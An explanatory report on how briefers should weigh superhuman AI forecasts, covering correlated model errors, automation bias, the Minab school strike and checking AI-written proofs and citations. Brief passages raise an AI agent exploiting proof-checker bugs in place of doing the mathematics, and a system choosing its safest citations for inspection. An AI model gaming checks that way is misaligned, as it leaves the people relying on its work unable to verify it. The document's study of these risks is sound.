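After the invasion, coalition forces found two suspicious trailers. Curveball looked at photographs and identified parts like those he had described, and in May 2003 the CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a hidden weapons programme. The trailers seemed to confirm the story that had made them look like weapons factories. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agencies withdrew all his reports. The CIA suspected that he had lied to win asylum.

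### How much is a second report worth?

Suppose a leader starts with a 20% chance that the factories exist, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report arrives that would be three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. It triples the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Three independent reports of this quality triple the odds three times:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, or 87%.

Three copies of one report leave the probability at 43%, because the copies would exist whether or not the original was true. A leader who mistakes them for separate reports ends up twice as confident as they should be.

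AI could produce such copies without anyone lying. An analyst at one agency might put a model's estimate in a report without mentioning the model. A second agency's system could then find the report in a shared database and repeat the figure, and a briefer might tell the president that two agencies agree.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A briefer who wants a second opinion could ask another company's model. Agreement between the two models is much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

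Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random would have given 33%. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

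The pattern persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. To estimate how much independent information *n* judges provide when their errors have correlation *ρ*, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

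*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For these three models, it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges.

When two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement still reduces the chance of error, but by much less than a leader would expect on hearing that two rival companies' systems had reached the same conclusion. Suppose that each model is wrong 8% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be wrong less than 1% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong about 5% of the time.

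Choosing a different supplier doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using an auditor from another model family didn't reduce the errors it shared with the judge it was meant to check. The leading models' errors had much less in common with those of small open models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A panel that included them was no more accurate by majority vote than the three best models alone.

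A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually got it wrong in the same way.

There is good evidence on the other side. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different developers solve problems separately. The models never all agreed on a wrong answer across 60 competition mathematics problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a broader test with up to ten answer options.

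Liu's explanation is that wrong answers usually differ when there are many ways to be wrong. If four mistaken models each independently have a 30% chance of making the same tempting error, the chance that all four make it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The competition problems had a thousand possible answers, so two models that made different mistakes would rarely give the same answer. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that are all wrong about it must agree. Agreement between models is therefore strong evidence for the result of a long calculation, but much weaker evidence for a yes-or-no forecast, such as that an army will cross a border.

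Direct evidence on forecasts points the same way, though less clearly than it first appears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are now old. Some of the correlation also reflects bad luck rather than shared mistakes, because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two excellent forecasters both gave 30% to something that then happened, their errors would be identical even if neither had made a mistake.

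But *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also found that the strongest general-purpose models made very similar forecasts. The best combination of only five forecasts came from four models, one of which had special training. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest finding models that differ by measuring how well a compression program can exploit patterns common to two models' writing. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. An agency that has a few hundred past questions with known answers can do better by counting how often two models miss the same ones.

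Asking one model the same question repeatedly provides even less confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers to each of many hard science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is weak by today's standards, but repeating a question to any model mainly shows how consistent the model is.

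### Does it pay to hide the machine?

A briefer may hide an AI system's role just so the leader will take a good forecast seriously. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people were trusted less if they admitted to using AI. Schilke and Reimann, who ran the experiments, found this whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports a 2022 finding that people were also less likely to believe news written by AI.

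Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use. Suppose a leader's trust in a briefer falls by 10 points if the briefer admits using AI and by 20 if the briefer is caught hiding it. A briefer who cares only about trust will then hide it if the chance of getting caught is below half. A disclosure rule won't change this much if nobody can check compliance, but a log of AI use that inspectors can read will. A rule that everyone follows also prevents leaders from favouring briefers who don't disclose their AI use.

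These experiments are a limited guide to how a president would react to seeing the same label every morning for a year, next to a record of accurate forecasts. The University of Arizona notes that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. Until it does, honest labelling may lead a leader to discount a forecast that deserved belief.

### Can an intelligence report cite an AI?

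Two CIA veterans discuss this question as "the sourcing problem" in *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, an episode of the podcast Intel at the Edge. How an analyst cites AI work should depend on what the AI did. A source is normally a person or instrument with access to the facts, such as a foreign ministry official or a satellite. A model that summarises ten cables has no access of its own, so the analyst should cite the cables. Counting the summary as an eleventh source would make the evidence look broader than it is, as the Iraq estimate did.

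When a superhuman system puts the chance of invasion at 30%, the main reason to believe the figure is the system's track record, because no set of cables shows that the chance is 30%. An analyst who cites only the cables conceals that reason. The report should therefore attribute the judgement to the system, as it would to a named expert.

The podcast also covers repeatability. Unlike a cable, which still contains the words the analyst read, a model may give a different answer when asked the same question again, so the citation has to lead to a saved copy of the original run. The saved copy would also help the agency withdraw the judgement if it later found a fault in the system. After the Iraq failure, the DIA began reissuing fabricators' reports with the warning electronically attached, so that analysts no longer had to remember which sources had lied.

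## When do people defer to AI too much, and when too little?

A leader who knows that a forecast came from an AI system, and how accurate the system has been, still has to decide how much the forecast should change their mind. The briefer has to make the same decision first, and usually already has an opinion.

People have died because operators deferred to automated systems too much, and because they deferred too little. In 2003 American Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faulty identification software and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,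 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The Patriot accidents are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking out and checking information oneself. The *Vincennes* crew's mistake was closer to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

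### How much weight does the briefer's own view deserve?

Psychologists measure how far advice moves people with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a briefer thinks there is a 10% chance of an invasion and then learns that the AI system's estimate is 30%. If the briefer moves to 15%, they have moved 5 of the 20 points toward the system's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 1 if they adopted the system's estimate and 0 if they ignored it.

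The right weight to give advice is the one that would make the final estimates most accurate over many questions of the same kind. If the advice is bad, the right weight may be low. People defer too much when they give advice more than the right weight, and too little when they give it less.

Suppose the system and the briefer each estimate how many thousand troops a country has near its border. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but the standard deviation of their errors (roughly, the typical size) is 5 for the system and 15 for the briefer. If the errors are independent, each estimate should be weighted in proportion to one over its squared standard deviation, which is 1/25 for the system and 1/225 for the briefer. The ratio is nine to one, so the briefer's estimate should get a weight of 0.1 and the system's estimate a weight of 0.9, which is the weight of advice.

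The errors may not be independent, because the briefer and the system read many of the same reports. If their correlation is *ρ*, the briefer's view deserves a weight of

(5² − *ρ* × 5 × 15) / (5² + 15² − 2*ρ* × 5 × 15).

At a correlation of one third, the numerator is 25 − 25 = 0, so the briefer's view deserves no weight. The gap between the two estimates then gives no indication of whether the system's estimate is too high or too low.

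| Weight of advice | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if they correlate at one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (briefer alone) | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 (equal averaging) | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Averaging two people's estimates works well when they are equally accurate. Two colleagues with independent errors of 15 would reduce their error to 10.6. But if a briefer averages their own estimate with that of a system three times as accurate, the result is much worse than the system's estimate alone. Even the best possible weighting would only reduce the error from 5.0 to 4.7. If the briefer would give their own view a weight of 0.2 or more, it would be better to leave the system's figure unchanged.

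How much a briefer should defer depends on whether the system or the briefer is more accurate on the question at hand. If the leader asks about the ageing dictator's son instead of the troops, and the errors are now 15 for the system and 5 for the briefer, a weight of advice of 0.9 produces an error of 13.5, nearly three times the briefer's error alone.

### Secrets and deception

The calculation also assumes that the briefer's estimate is only a rougher version of the system's. Sometimes the briefer has information the system lacked. Suppose the system puts the chance of invasion at 30%, but a cable arrived last night that the system did not have. If such a cable is four times as likely when an invasion is coming as when one is not, the odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a probability of 63%. A briefer who gave the cable a weight of 0.1 because the system is usually better would badly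 mislead the leader.

A briefer can also adjust the estimate too much. If the system already had satellite images of the troop movements that the cable describes, the cable should change the estimate much less. Where secrecy rules allow, the simplest solution is to give the system the cable and run the analysis again.

Deliberate deception is harder to allow for. The error of 5 comes from past cases, and an adversary who learns that a government relies on the system can stage whatever signs the system looks for. The errors would then all be in the direction the adversary wanted, when accuracy mattered most. Target recognition is a much simpler task, but it gives some idea of how far accuracy can fall in poor conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time,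 compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old, and they measure image recognition rather than political judgement.

Adversaries also fool people, as Curveball did. Possible deception is a reason to trust the system's past record less, but it doesn't by itself make the briefer's hunch more reliable.

### Who follows wrong advice?

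Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

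Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving advice from the AI. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much and that greater knowledge corrects this.

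The pattern fits their explanation, but people can change an answer without over-deferring. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong, and an "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than an untested one. The experiment is good evidence about who is easily swayed, but it can't show how people treat an adviser who is much more accurate than they are, which is the situation a briefer with superhuman analysis would be in.

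In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

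Both groups seemed far worse at accepting good advice. The cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because they count everyone who kept their first answer. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the measure covered every easy round with AI advice, so the 44% probably includes many cadets who were right the first time. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

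The cadets responded to what they heard about testing, which is a more useful result for briefers. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference. The young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Military training may explain the gap between the groups, but the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were volunteers from one course.

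Neither experiment is much like a political briefing. The answer was usually visible in the picture, the decision took seconds, and nobody had to defend it to a political leader. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduced it. A briefer has more time than someone with seven seconds to identify an aircraft and is much more accountable, but faces a far more complex question, so it is hard to say whether briefers would over-rely on AI more or less than the participants did.

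The same paper reports that officials who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm's risk score when a fault had made the score wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the calls, so they had information to compare with the score. A briefer without such information would find it much harder to notice a fault.

### Following the advice that suits you

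Officials may also follow an algorithm mainly when it confirms what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

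The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public, and one experiment after the scandal can't distinguish the two explanations.

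These participants were closer to a briefing's real audience than people identifying aircraft, though they were making hypothetical decisions about individuals and had no policy of their own to protect. A leader who has one might do worse. Suppose a hawkish minister always starts with an estimate of a 40% chance of war, and the system says 20% half the time and 60% the other half. If the minister adopts every 60% forecast and ignores every 20% one, the average weight of advice is 0.5, which looks reasonable, but the minister's final estimates average 50% while the system's forecasts average 40%. To detect this, an agency would have to compare how far the minister moved after welcome forecasts with how far the minister moved after unwelcome ones.

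### Do people improve the AI's answers?

A person working with an AI system usually does worse than the better of the two working alone. If people always gave AI the right weight, the combination would do at least as well on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

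In their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, they had found a similar shortfall of 0.23 in an almost entirely different set of studies. The new estimate comes from a small part of the evidence, and the results vary greatly between experiments. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks. The standard of comparison is slightly unfair too, because it is the score of the human or the AI, whichever did better in each experiment, and the higher score is partly luck. Even so, two analyses of largely separate evidence make it hard to assume that adding a human will improve an AI's judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, though they caution that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

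Medicine offers a clear example of people deferring to AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, barely better than the 74% of physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so people lose more by ignoring them.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) had 1,096 online participants predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. People without advice had an average Brier score of 0.281 (lower is better). Those who made a first guess and then always saw the algorithm's prediction scored 0.230, but the algorithm alone scored 0.198. The advice's measured influence averaged 0.32, so people generally stayed much closer to their first guess than to the algorithm's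 prediction. About 30% of the defendants in the data broke their terms, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.21 on typical cases, better than the people who had the advice.

When participants saw the algorithm's prediction only some of the time, its influence rose to about 0.8, even when those occasions were chosen at random. This suggests that people tune out advice that is always there, so a president who sees an AI forecast every morning might start to ignore it. The experiment also gives a reason to keep people involved. When participants saw the prediction only when it was closer to the truth than their own guess, they scored 0.175, better than the algorithm alone. Their own judgment added useful information, but this result depended on sorting the cases perfectly, which nobody can do before the outcome is known.

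People who underuse good advice can also accept bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice.

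A better system can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality, presumably because they had stopped looking for mistakes. But looking harder doesn't always improve the results. If a system answers 98 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a diligent reviewer who catches one of the two errors but overrules three correct answers lowers the total to 96. Overruling the system helps only if it is wrong more than half the times the reviewer overrules it, which is hard to achieve with a superhuman system.

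*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is an encouraging exception. In its question-answering experiment, people alone got just over a third of the answers right, while teams of people and AI systems got 81.7%. The teams would have got roughly three-quarters right by always taking the best AI answer available on the team. Their final answer differed from both AI responses only 7.7% of the time. People who know too little to answer a question may still recognise a good answer, or combine clues from two poor ones. A briefer could do something similar with a technical or historical question. It would be harder with a forecast, because a briefer can't tell just by looking whether 30% or 45% is the better estimate.

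### Should an expert machine replace your own judgement?

Philosophers have long debated how a layperson should treat an expert, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends the debate to machines. One side, associated with Linda Zagzebski, holds that an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons, not be added to them. Lange calls the machine version AI preemptionism. The main argument for it, the track-record argument, is that if the system is reliably more accurate than you, mixing in your own opinion risks making the answer worse.

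In the troop estimates, this isn't strictly true, since giving a briefer's independent view a weight of 0.1 improved on the system alone. But the improvement was tiny, and a weight above 0.2 would have made the estimate worse. Most people in Noti and Chen's experiment gave their own views far too much weight. Someone who can't judge their own reliability may therefore do better by following Zagzebski's rule, even though a perfect reasoner would not.

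Lange rejects the rule because an authority can overlook something that a layperson knows, and people may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered it. Lange adds that a doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no grounds for their conclusion, and that AI systems lack the hesitation and visible self-doubt that help people notice when a human expert is out of their depth. This last objection is weaker against a system that gives probabilities, because people can check whether its 60% forecasts come true less often than its 90% ones.

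Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the system's answer is one strong reason among others. He would withhold or reconsider deference if:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

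Otherwise, he says, the user should defer, which brings him close to the view he rejects. On an ordinary question about massed armies, the briefer should pass on the system's 30% under either view, so the disagreement is about the exceptions.

Lange's exceptions are sensible, and last night's cable is a clear case of new evidence. Deception is a less obvious exception, though a system that nobody has tested against a deceptive opponent is arguably outside its validated area when it faces one. But the user decides when an exception applies, and a briefer who dislikes a forecast can nearly always think of something the system might have missed. The exceptions would be harder to abuse if the briefer had to name the missing fact and say how far it should move the estimate.

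Lange also argues that people who keep reasoning for themselves are less likely to lose their expertise. That is a good reason for briefers to write down their own estimate before they see the system's, but not to let their estimate change the figure the leader hears.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed ways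 to attack each target. Critics soon blamed the school strike on AI.

According to most accounts, the military was using an old record. The school building had once been part of a naval base, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015. Just Security describes the school as having public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers reportedly drew up the coordinates without checking more recent images.

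Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They thought the base had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades, and that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have found the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found the central failures were that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its databases were not connected.

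By July the story had changed, with three sources telling CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Some of the warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. The review also cited cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

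Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven also used Anthropic's model Claude. Albergotti says Claude was used to scan and summarise documents, whereas The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

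The claim that investigators blamed over-reliance on AI rests on press accounts of a document the public can't read. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. A fuller investigation began the same month, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its results.

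Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a middle position that fits most of these accounts, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but carried it quickly into decisions and left fewer chances to verify it. Whether this was over-deference to AI depends on details that remain secret. If reviewers approved the school as a target because Maven had recommended it, they trusted the system too much. If Maven only displayed an entry from an old list, they trusted a database that people had compiled. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, officials also deferred too little to AI by ignoring a correct automated warning.

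A briefer could repeat the mistake without overrating the AI. A system can reason well from a record that nobody has updated since 2015, and its assessment will still carry today's date.

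## How can a briefer vouch for analysis they could not have produced?

A look at a recent photograph would have shown that the building in Minab was a school. A briefer can make that kind of check on any analysis, including a superhuman one, but they can't confirm a superhuman analysis's central inference by working it out again. They can still vouch for that inference if they know which tests it has passed, much as a pharmacist can vouch for a drug they couldn't have invented.

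The tests vary widely in strength. A formal proof can remove nearly all doubt about a mathematical claim, while the system's own account of its reasoning provides very little evidence that its analysis is correct.

### Letting a computer check the proof

Formal proofs are written in a language, such as Lean, that is strict enough for a computer to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

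The people who maintain Lean certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles, meaning that the computer can process all of it without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Independent checking programs accept the proof.

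Alpöge could not have worded the Riemann hypothesis to suit his proof, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics (KIberblick, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026). *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on that statement more than a year earlier.

The technical checks were just as thorough. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could cheat by adding an axiom that assumed the result. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same file, so it matters less that Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped to write the proof.

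They used several checking programs because any one of them might have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof, and Breitner wrote one of them.

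According to KIberblick, nobody yet understood the proof two days after the release. But a briefer who knew no number theory could have told a president that the Riemann hypothesis was true and explained why the president should believe it.

The weak point of a computer-checked proof is the statement it proves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the computer would accept the proof.

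Buzzard also looked at the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a briefer who told a minister that a computer had checked all 290 would have been wrong about those. Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. Somebody would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what one recent proof about finite groups establishes, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

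The gap is wider when a minister wants to know whether a foreign power can read the ministry's cables. A theorem might show that an attacker can recover a secret key after seeing a million messages encrypted with it. If the ministry changes its keys every hour, the cables may be safe even though the theorem is true. Only someone who knows how the ministry uses its keys can confirm this, but they don't need to follow the proof.

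### What a panel of experts can add

The Lean library Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but sometimes people have to decide what the right statement is. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, to review. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

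The committee found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had concluded that for a problem like this, the hard question is whether the theorem that was proved is the one that was announced, since a computer can settle whether the proof is valid.

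Leaders are especially likely to hear the announced version. A briefer who said that AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory would have overstated this result, which did not include the proof of a "mass gap" that the problem also requires. Similarly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the claim in OpenAI's published material on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was narrower than the one it had announced.

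The Yang–Mills committee kept the material private while reviewing it, and other scientists objected. It eventually released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, and said the physics community should set the policy on delays. A government panel would face the same trade-off between review and speed, with less time. A minister who has to decide by Thursday can't wait a month for a review, and may have to act on analysis marked as unassessed.

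Experts also make mistakes. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' answers on nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in those solutions instead. After corrections, Astra scored 49 out of 50, so about five of the experts' answers had been wrong.

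A panel that compared the system's conclusions with its own would have counted those five as mistakes by the AI. But the experts could see the errors once Astra had pointed them out, and one physicist admitted that a wrong answer was his. Experts can often recognise a sound argument that they could not have found. They are much less useful for checking a forecast that puts the chance of invasion at 30%, because there may be no argument they can follow line by line.

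### Checking a random sample of sources

Most intelligence analysis combines facts with inferences that nobody can prove. A member of the briefer's staff can still check the facts by picking citations at random, looking up each source, and confirming that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it.

Suppose a report cites 200 facts, ten of which are wrong, and the staff check 30. The chance that all ten errors are among the 170 facts they leave out is

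170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191,

or about 19%. They therefore have an 81% chance of finding at least one error.

After 30 checks that find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that puts this limit at 3/*n* after *n* clean checks. If the rate were higher, a sample this size would come up clean less than 5% of the time. For a report with exactly 200 facts, the limit is slightly lower, at 17 errors, or 8.5%. Finding a very small number of errors takes many more checks. If only two of the 200 facts were wrong, the staff would have to check 155 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

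At five minutes each, 30 checks take two and a half hours, which is most of the time a briefer has to prepare before dawn, so the staff need to do them the day before. They should choose the sample after the system has finished the report. They should also choose it themselves, because the system could pick its safest citations for inspection.

Random sampling treats all facts as equally important, which they rarely are. If a report cited 199 correct facts about Iraqi trailers and one false claim by Curveball, a random sample of 30 would include the false claim only 15% of the time. It makes more sense to check every fact that would change the conclusion if it were wrong, and to sample the rest.

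Even a perfect result shows only that the report matches its sources. The label on the school in Minab would have passed, because the military's database described the building as part of a naval base. Checkers also need to ask how old the source is and whether anyone has confirmed it since. Somebody also has to search for evidence the report left out, because opening its citations won't reveal that the system ignored a cable that contradicted its conclusion.

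AI could check all 200 citations in minutes, and staff could then sample its checks instead of the original facts. This would probably catch far more errors than checking 30 by hand. But a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the analyst will miss some of the errors that matter, so people should still check the most important facts themselves.

### How good is the track record?

A briefer can use the AI's record of past forecasts to test its inferences as well as its facts. The Brier score, where lower is better, works well for questions that come up often, such as whether a currency will fall by a certain date, but less well for rare crises.

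Suppose a system has forecast 100 border crises, of which three ended in invasion. It gave a 40% chance of invasion in seven of them and 1% in the other 93, and all three invasions were among the seven. Its Brier score is

(3 × 0.6² + 4 × 0.4² + 93 × 0.01²) / 100 = 0.017.

Someone who knew only that about 3% of such crises end in invasion, and forecast 3% every time, would score 0.029, so the system looks much better. Suppose, though, that one of the three invasions had happened in a crisis where the system's forecast was 1%.

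| Forecaster | Invasions among the seven crises given 40% | Invasions among the 93 given 1% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, no invasion missed | 3 | 0 | 0.017 |
| System, one invasion missed | 2 | 1 | 0.025 |
| "3%" every time | – | – | 0.029 |

One invasion cancels about two thirds of the system's advantage. For this purpose, a briefer with 100 scored cases effectively has only three, though 100 might seem like plenty.

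Checking calibration takes even more cases. To confirm that events the system rates at 30% happen between 20% and 40% of the time, an agency needs about 80 forecasts of 30%. If four such crises occurred each year, collecting these forecasts would take 20 years, and the agency would have replaced the model many times by then.

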